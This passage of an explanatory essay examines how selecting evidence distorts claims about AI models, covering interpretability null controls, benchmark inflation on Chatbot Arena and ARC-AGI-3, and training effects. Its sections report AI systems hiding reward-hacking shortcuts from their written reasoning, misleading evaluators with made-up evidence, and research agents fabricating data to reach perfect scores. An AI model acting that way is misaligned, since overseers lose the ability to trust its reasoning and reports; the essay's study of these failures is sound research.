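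The 82.1 percent is neither a share of wrong labels nor a rate for automatic ones. It also counts matches between different layers and between the two models, where similar features might reasonably have the same name. Of the 106 labels used more than once, 60 appeared in at least two layers. The collection includes many features about closely related points of grammar, so a random sample might have fewer matches. (The source lists 747 features, and the paper's explanation of how this became 722 doesn't add up, but 25 features would not change much.)

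McCann expects automatic labels to collide at least as often as human-written ones, because the programs that write them have less evidence and select labels that score well. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure it, and a language model could also write longer, more specific labels than people do, which might make collisions less common.

McCann proposes, but did not run, a discrimination score that tests a label against similar features, or neighbours. The judge sees one text that activates only the labelled feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and picks the one that fits the label better. A label that fits both features equally well should score about 50 percent. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the test takes roughly 32 times as much computation as an ordinary score.

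A version that takes less compute divides the ordinary score by the number of features with the same label, so "plural nouns" would lose about 99 percent of its score. This version counts only exact matches, so labeling one of the features "nouns in the plural" would easily get around it.

### Showing only the strongest examples

A labelling model receives selected evidence, because the program picks texts by how strongly they activate the feature. Suppose a feature is strongly active on 100 plural nouns in algebra texts and weakly active on 9,900 plural nouns in other texts. The 20 strongest examples would all come from algebra texts. The label "plural nouns in algebra" would fit every example shown but only 1 percent of the cases in which the feature is active.

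Testing the label on examples chosen at random from all 10,000 would reveal the problem, but testing it on more of the strongest examples would not. A judge who followed the label would miss nearly all of the random examples.

Labels can also be too broad. If a feature is active only on plural nouns in algebra, the label "plural nouns" fits every text that activates it. A judge using that label would wrongly predict activity on plural nouns in other texts, but these errors barely affect the score if the test includes few such texts. McCann describes earlier work that corrects for this by adding texts that resemble the active ones but don't activate the feature.

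The labellers often knew that their 722 labels were incomplete. They added notes to 70 features, and 39 of those notes contained qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". One feature labelled "plural nouns" was active in algebra, and another in scientific and coding texts. A user who sees only the label misses that information.

### Explaining an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that appeared to respond. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some tests came out positive by chance.

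*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, collects similar results from neural networks. Several popular interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

| Method | What it looks for | Result on untrained or randomised networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature attribution | Which parts of an input mattered | Maps can still look plausible |
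| Probing | Information that a simple classifier can read from the activity | Classifiers can still be accurate |
| Sparse autoencoders | Features with a recognisable meaning | Features can still seem interpretable |
| Circuit discovery | Parts that produce a behaviour | Many incompatible circuits can fit |
| Causal abstraction | Activity that matches the steps of an algorithm | A match can exist even though the network learned no algorithm |

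Chance only partly explains why a wrong account can score highly. A network with random weights still passes on information about its input, and a simple classifier called a probe can read it. For example, if certain words are common in favourable film reviews, a probe may accurately predict a review's sentiment from traces of those words, even though the network never learned anything about sentiment.

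A null control runs the same analysis on something known to lack the effect, in this case a randomised network. The test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has four steps:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as the probe's accuracy.
2. Make B copies of the network with random weights.
3. Apply the whole method to each copy and record its score.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network, and calculate p = (1 + that number)/(B + 1).

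If three of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 4 percent. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual 5 percent limit. The control has to repeat any search run on the trained network. If a researcher reports the best of twelve layers, the control should also use the best of twelve layers from each random copy.

The researchers tried this on BERT, an older language model, with 1,000 film reviews and 100 random copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. In a second test, on parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

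Given these results, the probe's accuracy is not good evidence that training put information about sentiment or grammar in the other layers, though those layers may still contain some.

A third test used Pythia-160m, another small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random copies kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers representing each word or part of a word before any layer processes it. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location. The random layers reduced this to about 38 percent by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained model's last layers therefore passed the test, but most of the location information the probe found was already in the embeddings.

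If the copies had also used random embeddings, the trained layers would have received credit for that information. The choice of control therefore affects the result, and a researcher could try several controls and report the most flattering one. The paper recommends stating which control was used, and acknowledges that its framework doesn't stop anyone from choosing a task that favours a particular explanation.

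A null control also doesn't help researchers choose between two explanations that both score better than the control. The paper gives an example in which two parts, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either part is 1. A circuit with only A or only B reproduces the output perfectly. Preferring smaller circuits therefore rules out the circuit with both parts, which correctly describes how the network works.

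Now suppose that A encodes an applicant's gender and B encodes their occupation, and that the two are perfectly correlated in the data. A lender could report the circuit with only B, and that circuit would get a perfect score.

An auditor could expose the omission by setting A to 1 while the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both parts matches the network on every such test. Choosing the test is easy with two known parts, but in a large network, alternative pathways may operate only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal them.

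## How much does reporting the best of many runs inflate a score?

A researcher who tries a probe on twelve layers of a network and reports only the highest accuracy has picked the best of twelve noisy measurements. Developers do the same when they test many versions of a model and publish only the highest score. That score will usually be too high, even if every test was fair.

Suppose two versions of a model are equally good, and each would score 1,200 on a test without noise. On a real test, each version's score is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low, so each score is right on average. In three of the four possible outcomes, at least one version scores 1,210. In the fourth, both score 1,190. The higher of the two scores therefore averages 1,205.

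The more versions are tested, the more likely it is that one gets a very lucky score. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score will be too high, on average, by the standard error (the typical size of an error) times a number that depends only on how many versions there are. For 27 versions that number is 2.00, so with a standard error of 10 points, the best score is about 20 points too high on average.

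| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess with a standard error of 10 points |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 100 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 32 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of versions. It is also proportional to the standard error, so a test with four times as many questions would halve every figure in the table.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The optimizer's curse*. They were writing about decision analysis, where a company might estimate the value of several projects and choose the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, but the highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard errors above zero. They suggest that repeated disappointments like this may be one reason decision makers distrust such analyses.

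Versions of a model usually do differ in quality, so a high score is partly deserved. Let μ be the average true quality of the versions, τ the standard deviation of their true quality, and σ the standard error of a score. If quality and errors are both normally distributed, the best estimate for a version with score x is

estimate = μ + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) × (x − μ)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each score toward the average. When τ and σ are equal, the fraction is 1/2, which halves the score's distance from the average. For example, if the average is 1,200, a version that scored 1,228 gets an estimate of 1,214.

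The table below shows what to expect from the best of 27 versions when σ is 10 points.

| Spread in true quality (τ) | Best score, above average | Its true quality, above average | Inflation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 22 | 4 | 18 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

The inflation shrinks as the versions' true scores move further apart, because the top-scoring version is then more likely to be the best one. Smith and Winkler found the same pattern, and their 2007 correction confirmed it after a simulation error had affected their original figures.

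The formula doesn't contain the number of versions, so someone who has all 27 scores can estimate μ and τ from them and correct the winner's score without adjusting further for the search. A reader who sees only the winning score can't estimate μ or τ from it, so the losing scores are useful even to someone who only cares about the winner. This kind of correction is a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one from the following year both use this approach.

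### Very large errors

Shrinking every score by the same fraction works when errors are normally distributed, because such errors are almost never enormous. Heavy-tailed errors are sometimes enormous, since a bug in a grading program might give a model full marks for tasks it never completed.

Suppose true quality and errors both have a standard deviation of 10 points, but the errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails. An error of more than 60 points then occurs in about one in 1,000 tests, compared with about one in a billion if the errors are normally distributed.

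| Score above average | Expected true quality above average, normal errors | Expected true quality above average, heavy-tailed errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 60 | 30 | 8 |
| 100 | 50 | 4 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a version that scores 100 points above average is probably worse than one that scores 30 above. It is practically impossible for a version to be 100 points better than average, so the score must come mostly from a huge error and is almost no evidence of quality. The harder someone selects, the closer the winner's expected quality gets to the average, until selection is useless.

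Picking the highest score becomes harmful if whatever causes the large errors also makes the model worse. For example, if some versions have learned to exploit a grading bug instead of doing the tasks, the highest-scoring version may be worse than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem on the tail of the gap between measure and goal concerns the difference between harmful and harmless selection.

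Luo and colleagues found errors like this when they tested the two AI research programs described earlier. They gave the programs a classification task and secretly flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels at random, so even a perfect method would be expected to score only 80 or 70 percent. In 20 runs, most of the accuracies reported by The AI Scientist v2 were close to those limits, but three were 100 percent and one was 97.5 percent. In all four, the program had used only part of the data or made up its own, so picking the best of the 20 runs would have meant picking an invalid one.

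### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site converts these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates competitors' strength from their wins and losses. A model with a 20-point lead over another should win about 53 percent of their contests, and one with a 100-point lead about 64 percent.

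*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million contests covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies tested many versions privately and published only the score of the one they preferred. For January to March 2025, it identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for vision models. The paper found none from academic labs. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

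"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes an experiment on how private testing affects Chatbot Arena scores. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The paper also reports conflicting results from a simulation with versions that score 1,200 on average. In one place, testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 raises it by about 50.

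Arena disputed much of this in *Our response*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, and estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes would raise a score by only about 11 points. It also denied giving large companies special treatment, saying that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that the simulated gain depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed.

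A rough calculation shows how much of the gain could come from luck. When two models are evenly matched, a difference of 1 percentage point in the win rate corresponds to about 7 points of score. After 1,000 votes, the standard error of the win rate is about 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 points of score.

| Votes per version | Standard error | Excess, best of 27 | Excess, best of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
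| 1,000 | 11 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 7 | 8 |

Arena's figure of 11 points is close to the 14 in this table. Luck alone would add 100 points to the best of 10 versions only if each version had received about 30 votes, so Arena is right that the larger simulated figure greatly overstates the effect of noise.

Its point about overlapping margins is weaker, because identical models should have overlapping margins, and a company could still publish the 1,069 and withdraw the 1,052. With margins like those in the Cohere test, taking the better score of two identical copies adds about 6 points on average.

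The two sides also disagree about what counts as inflation. Singh and colleagues simulated a company whose models were slightly worse on average than a competitor's but which ranked higher because it could test several models and choose the best. If the chosen model is better than the competitor's single entry, the ranking is correct. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is part of what a benchmark is for. That is reasonable as long as the version Arena's voters prefer is also better for other uses.

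Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70 percent. This raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent but had limited benefits on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. Private testing also gives companies more Arena data. Cohere collected 5.9 percent of the prompts when it had one version on the site and 19.4 percent when it had three.

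New votes reduce the inflation because they come from people who had no part in the selection. If a version was selected on 3,000 votes that inflated its score by 11 points, 3,000 new votes would halve the inflation, and 27,000 new votes would reduce it to about 1 point. If the site discarded the old votes, the inflation would disappear at once.

Under its May 2025 policy, LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, flagged a score only if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Under the policy it published on April 30, Arena (2026) treats the score of any model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the company can no longer stop the test or keep the score private. Companies can still test multiple unreleased versions, withdraw them and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had called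 for publishing every score and strictly limiting private versions, such as to three at a time, but the 2026 policy includes neither change.

### One model, two scores

Even with a single model, a company can choose among test setups. In ARC-AGI-3, AI systems have to work out unfamiliar games without instructions. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the test, as saying that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one.

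The standard setup is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
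| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points on the standard setup, but someone who compared Astra's 100 percent with Fable's 81.2 percent would conclude that Astra was well ahead.

A company can choose which score to emphasise even when both are public. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the day the model launched. ARC Prize's testing policy is to report the two setups separately and label them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the 99.9 percent score in its opening paragraph.

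That score was also the highest of six, one for each level of reasoning effort ARC Prize tested. The level made little difference on the adapted setup, where scores ranged from 96.7 to 99.9 percent. On the standard setup they ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, so the choice of level could matter more than the choice of model.

Companies have good reasons to want their own setup. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, officially scored 7.8 percent on a setup that discarded its reasoning after every action. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* described running it again with the reasoning kept and long conversations condensed. ARC Prize responded that it used a standardised setup to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both positions make sense, since the standardised setup compares models under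 the same conditions and OpenAI's setup measures what a customer could get from the model. But OpenAI changed the settings after seeing a low score, and a company that had scored well would have had less reason to look for better ones.

Averaging over more runs reduces the effect of luck, but it would not change the gap between setups. Readers can correct for that gap only if they know which setup produced each score.

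### Choosing which benchmarks to show

A company that announces a new model also chooses which benchmarks to report. Suppose two models are equally good overall, and the difference between their scores on each benchmark is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. On 20 benchmarks, each model will lead on about 10. If one company reports only the benchmarks on which its model leads, readers will see that model win every comparison, by an average of about 4 points.

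Running the same benchmarks again may not remove that lead, because some of the wins could reflect real strengths in particular subjects. It would still be a mistake to treat those wins as evidence that the model is better overall.

The evidence from recent launches is anecdotal and doesn't show how often companies choose benchmarks by their results. Mowshowitz described the graphs in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 announcement as "somewhat selected" to make the models look good, and noted that some showed only OpenAI's models, though readers could click through to further results. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reported that OpenAI gave no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work, although OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence partly in terms of such work. The model may have done badly, or OpenAI may not have run the test or may have considered it out of date.

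### Automated research systems

Controlled experiments can provide better evidence because the researchers know every available option. In Luo and colleagues' study, The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy benchmarks when it could see previous scores, and it often chose experiments by their test results. Agent Laboratory, the other program in the study, also relied on test results, though less heavily. It picked the candidate with the best training and validation results in 78.5 percent of trials, but this fell to 43.5 percent after the researchers reversed the test results. It picked the worst candidate in 1 percent of trials before the reversal and 10 percent after.

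Neither Agent Laboratory nor the AI Scientist v2 appeared to choose measures of accuracy because they were flattering. Luo and colleagues invented two equally reasonable measures, one based on shape and one on colour, then altered the test labels so that one or the other came out lower. When the shape-based measure was listed first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether or not it gave the higher score. When the colour-based measure was listed first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead, some of which it had made up. A reader who saw only one of these papers could easily mistake an arbitrary choice of measure for a self-serving one.

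Luo and colleagues had a language model audit each project using its paper, code and logs. The model detected 87 percent of the projects with inappropriate benchmark choices, but also wrongly flagged 42 percent of those without them.

The study measured how often the programs chose by test results, but not how many points this added to their scores. The researchers used 10,000 test examples here, which gives a standard error of 0.4 percentage points at 80 percent accuracy. Luck would therefore make the best of five equally good candidates look at most about half a point too good. On a benchmark with 100 questions, the excess could be nearly 5 points. Candidates that answer the same questions often share some of their luck, which tends to make the real figures lower. A large test set does not protect against the invalid runs that scored 100 percent, and a program that tries more experiments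 has more chances to produce such a run.

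## What happens when a model is trained on the evidence it shows?

Training can change which evidence a model produces, whereas in the examples so far a person or program chose among results that already existed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a judge (a person, another model or a formula) scores each attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends on the answer, reasoning or explanation shown to the judge, training favours whatever evidence the judge scores highly, and so selects evidence even if nobody meant to withhold any.

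Suppose a model writes programs that have to pass a set of tests, and a program that passes earns 1 point. An honest attempt passes half the time, so it earns 0.5 points on average. A shortcut, such as copying the expected outputs into the program, always passes. The model usually mentions the shortcut in the reasoning it writes before answering, and a judge who reads about it there deducts 0.8 points, leaving 0.2. If the model doesn't mention the shortcut, it still earns the full point.

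Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of training gives each kind of attempt a share proportional to

original share × e^(reward/β)

A smaller β means that training pursues the reward harder.

| | Honest attempts | Mentioned shortcuts | Unmentioned shortcuts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
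| Before training | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| After training, β = 0.2 | 74% | 4% | 22% |
| After training, β = 0.1 | 21% | 0.2% | 79% |

With β at 0.2, shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning fall by about four fifths, but total shortcuts rise from 20 to 26 percent of attempts. The judge's deduction still limits shortcuts at this stage. Without it, 75 percent of attempts would be shortcuts, although nine in ten of those would still be mentioned in the reasoning.

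### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case at Google, a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

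During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen less discussion of shortcuts and concluded that the model was taking fewer. As a rough estimate, if the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent, from 100 to 126, the reasoning would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126. Unmentioned shortcuts would therefore have risen from 11 to 46.

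A reader who knew that the model sometimes left shortcuts out of its reasoning could still get this wrong. Someone who had measured the original rate, at which the reasoning mentioned 88.8 percent of shortcuts, would assume that training left it unchanged and scale the 80 up to about 90. That still looks like an improvement on 100.

In a comparable run that hid the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate throughout training. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The drawback is that a developer who sees a model planning a shortcut can't use that directly to discourage it.

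A training setting unrelated to shortcuts can also put pressure on a model's reasoning. In experiments with open models, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that adding a KL penalty led a model to take shortcuts while writing as if it were solving the problem. This is probably because the penalty applies to the reasoning too, and ordinary-looking reasoning is closer to what the original model would have written than an open discussion of cheating.

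### People as judges

An earlier experiment used people as judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people rate well or that a second model predicts they would rate well. In one task, models answered questions about long passages, and in the other they wrote programs. Evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an output was correct.

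After training, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and 18.3 points for the programs. The models defended wrong answers about the passages with cherry-picked or made-up evidence and subtly flawed arguments. Some of their programs were wrong but passed every test the evaluators wrote.

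Later work has weakened this result. In 2025, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that bugs had made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. The debate-training experiment described earlier is better evidence that a model can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes, though the judge was a weaker AI model rather than a person.

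### Rewarding a lawyerly style

A formula can be even easier to exploit than a person. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for being right. They also tracked how lawyerly each response looked, using a diagnostic score from 0 to 1.

| | Before training | After training |
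| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, out of all 320 questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Diagnostic score | 0.836 | 0.982 |

Accuracy fell because the model mostly stopped giving answers. The instructions required the answer at the end, but responses grew until they reached the length limit. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model learned to avoid committing itself or ran out of room. They could find out by testing it again with a higher limit.

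Training may not have made the model worse at law. It was no better than guessing beforehand, and it gave only about 35 answers afterward, too few to tell whether its accuracy when it did answer had changed. The experiment used one model and one training run, and few developers would leave correctness out of the reward. But a small reward for correctness might not have been enough. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 on the formula, while the average response late in training scored about 1.0, so a correct answer would have had to earn more than 2 extra points for the short response to score as well.

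The diagnostic score did not help detect the problem. It depended almost entirely on length, which the reward also favoured, so it ended up near its maximum for both right and wrong responses. Checking the format of the citations did not help either, because all 12 case names that the researchers extracted from a smaller set of responses looked plausible, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times. Only a search of a case database could show which ones the model had made up.

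### Training for faithfulness

Developers could instead reward a model for faithful explanations. But as with circuits, a higher score on a faithfulness test may not mean a more faithful explanation. One way to check is to train the model on one test and score its explanations on others.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, did this with three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Four of their six tests alter the model's written reasoning and check what happens to its confidence in its answer:

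- Early answering cuts the reasoning short.
- Adding a mistake inserts an error into one step and has the model continue from there.
- Filler replaces the reasoning with meaningless symbols.
- Paraphrasing rewords the first part without changing its meaning.

If the model relies on its reasoning, the first three tests should lower its confidence in its original answer, but the fourth, paraphrasing, shouldn't. The fifth test compares which words of the question affect the reasoning with which words affect the answer. The sixth makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind each reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes.

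For each question, the researchers sampled several pieces of reasoning and scored them on one test. They then trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring piece or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. This is the same as reporting the best of many runs, except that the best one is used for training.

Training on one of the four tests that alter the reasoning improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases for science questions and 51 of 72 for logic questions. If training on one test had no effect on the others, about 36 of 72 scores would improve by chance. The gains are therefore partly general, but a developer who measured only the test used in training would often be wrong to assume that the others had improved.

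Improving on some of the tests can mean doing worse on others. A model that became more sensitive to every change in its reasoning would do better when someone added a mistake to that reasoning and worse when someone paraphrased it. Sun and colleagues mention that gains did not reliably carry over between these two tests.

Training on the unlearning test worked more consistently, improving scores on the other tests in 47 of 55 cases. Training on the other tests improved unlearning scores in 40 of 48 cases, but by very different amounts. On science questions, training with filler achieved about 83 percent of the gain from training directly on the unlearning test, while training with added mistakes achieved about a fifth. The gain from direct training was itself small, roughly 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

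### Making fewer claims

A model may also be able to raise its score by explaining less. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) studies an AI agent that designs machine-learning programs and gives reasons for its choices. When the agent says an input is important, a verifier removes that input, retrains the program and measures how much accuracy falls. The agent's score is the average fall across its claims.

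Suppose the agent makes eight claims, of which four are right. If removing each of those four inputs lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points and removing the others does nothing, the score is 1 point. Leaving out the other four claims would double the score without changing the program. (The version of the score used in the experiments tests some claims together, so the gain can be smaller.)

Lee and colleagues didn't train the agent but ran a search that used the scores to guide its next proposals. Even when they gave the verifier's score far more weight than accuracy, the agent didn't shorten its lists of claims. It was able to, since an explicit instruction cut the number of claims by 18 to 35 percent on four of six datasets. They don't take this as evidence that the score is hard to exploit. The feedback never mentioned the number of claims, and no search lasted longer than 38 proposals,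 so the agent had little chance to discover that shorter lists could raise its score.

They also let the agent test up to four inputs before it stated its reasons, like the reporter who works out all twenty digits first. On four of the six datasets, the agent then made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed. Most of these changes were no bigger than the difference between two runs with identical settings.

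The clearest warning sign was on a credit-scoring dataset, where the share of claims that passed rose from 40 to 50 percent while the score on new data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. Part of that fall may be an artefact of the scoring method, which caps the results of programs with ten inputs or fewer. Only the agent with early access produced such programs on this dataset.

### Do explanations still help predict behaviour?

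Models' explanations may still be informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They asked 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, to answer questions and explain their answers. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas.

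Five other AI models then predicted its answer to a similar question, such as one about a patient who differed in one or two characteristics. They did this once without the explanation and once with it, for 7,000 pairs of questions. The researchers calculated

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, they close 9 of the remaining 30 points, a gain of 30 percent.

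Explanations raised prediction accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which closed 11 to 37 percent of the gap to perfect prediction. A model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests the explanations contain some information about how the model decides, rather than just plausible arguments for the answer.

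But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading: all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The broader pattern gives little support for reading this example as concealed bias, even though it looks that way. On census data about income, explanations were more likely to be highly misleading when the two people differed in education or occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect on the rate. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant information.

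The favourable results come from released models answering ordinary questions, and those models were not trained on the predictors' accuracy. In Google's run, training penalised the model for mentioning one particular thing. A model's explanations can be useful on most questions and still leave out whatever the judge penalised, and the omission would barely change a test score averaged over thousands of ordinary questions.

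How much the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned 63.6 percent of its shortcuts, so a reader could have found plenty of examples in its reasoning. But a reader who used that reasoning to judge whether the training had reduced shortcuts would have reached the opposite of the correct conclusion.

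## Can proofs and formal explanation scores resist selection?

People can raise most of the scores described so far by choosing what goes into them. Proofs are harder to exploit this way. As with the earlier estimator that accepted only proven bounds, someone who chooses a proof to mislead can make a guarantee too low to be useful, but can't make it false.

### Proving a network's accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained 151 networks, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92 percent of the time.

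There are only about 17 million possible inputs, so testing every one is feasible and counts as a proof. But this takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and that number grows exponentially with the length of the list. Shorter proofs rely on an explanation of how the network works. A transformer gives each number a share of its "attention", which determines how much that number influences the output. These networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower number, then copy whatever they attend to, so they usually output the largest number.

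The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, nearly all of which use this account to some degree. One shows that a network must be correct on a list if it is correct on certain simpler lists with at most three different numbers, which leaves far fewer cases to check. Shorter proofs check even less and assume the worst case for the rest.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
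| Test every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Check less and assume the worst about the rest | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Same, without one technique for combining errors | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |
| Cruder approximation of one component | 2²¹ (2 million) | 0.0003% |

A hostile reporter could publish only the last proof, which is correct but almost uninformative. A reader who has several proofs can use the highest guarantee, because the highest of 102 valid lower bounds is still a valid lower bound. This avoids the inflation that comes from picking the best of 27 noisy test scores.

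The guarantee can also be used to score the explanation behind the proof. Causal scrubbing replaces the parts an explanation leaves out with random alternatives, so errors can cancel. But a proof has to allow for the worst alternatives, so leaving out something important lowers the guarantee. Gross and colleagues found some evidence that the score tracks faithfulness. Several of their short proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of each number, and these proofs gave higher guarantees for networks where this was closer to the truth.

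### Choosing what to prove

Someone still has to decide which statement to prove. These guarantees cover average accuracy when every list is equally likely. The networks' copying mechanism is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one in 7,000 lists consists entirely of such numbers. A network could get all of those lists wrong and still be 99.98 percent accurate. A developer who knew about this weakness could prove a high overall accuracy and never mention small numbers. The method also works for other sets of inputs, so a customer could ask for a separate proof about small numbers, but they would have to know to ask for it.

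The larger obstacle is scale. Parts of a network that nobody understands look like noise, and a proof has to allow for the worst way small errors might combine. When the researchers simplified several components of the attention calculation separately, each simplification introduced only a small error, but the provable limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

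They also tested the approach on 604 more networks, using lists of various lengths, but all had a single layer and lacked components that larger models use. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later projects on compact proofs and presents the method as a way to evaluate any explanation of a network's mechanism. ARC, which supported the original work, considers proofs unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks.

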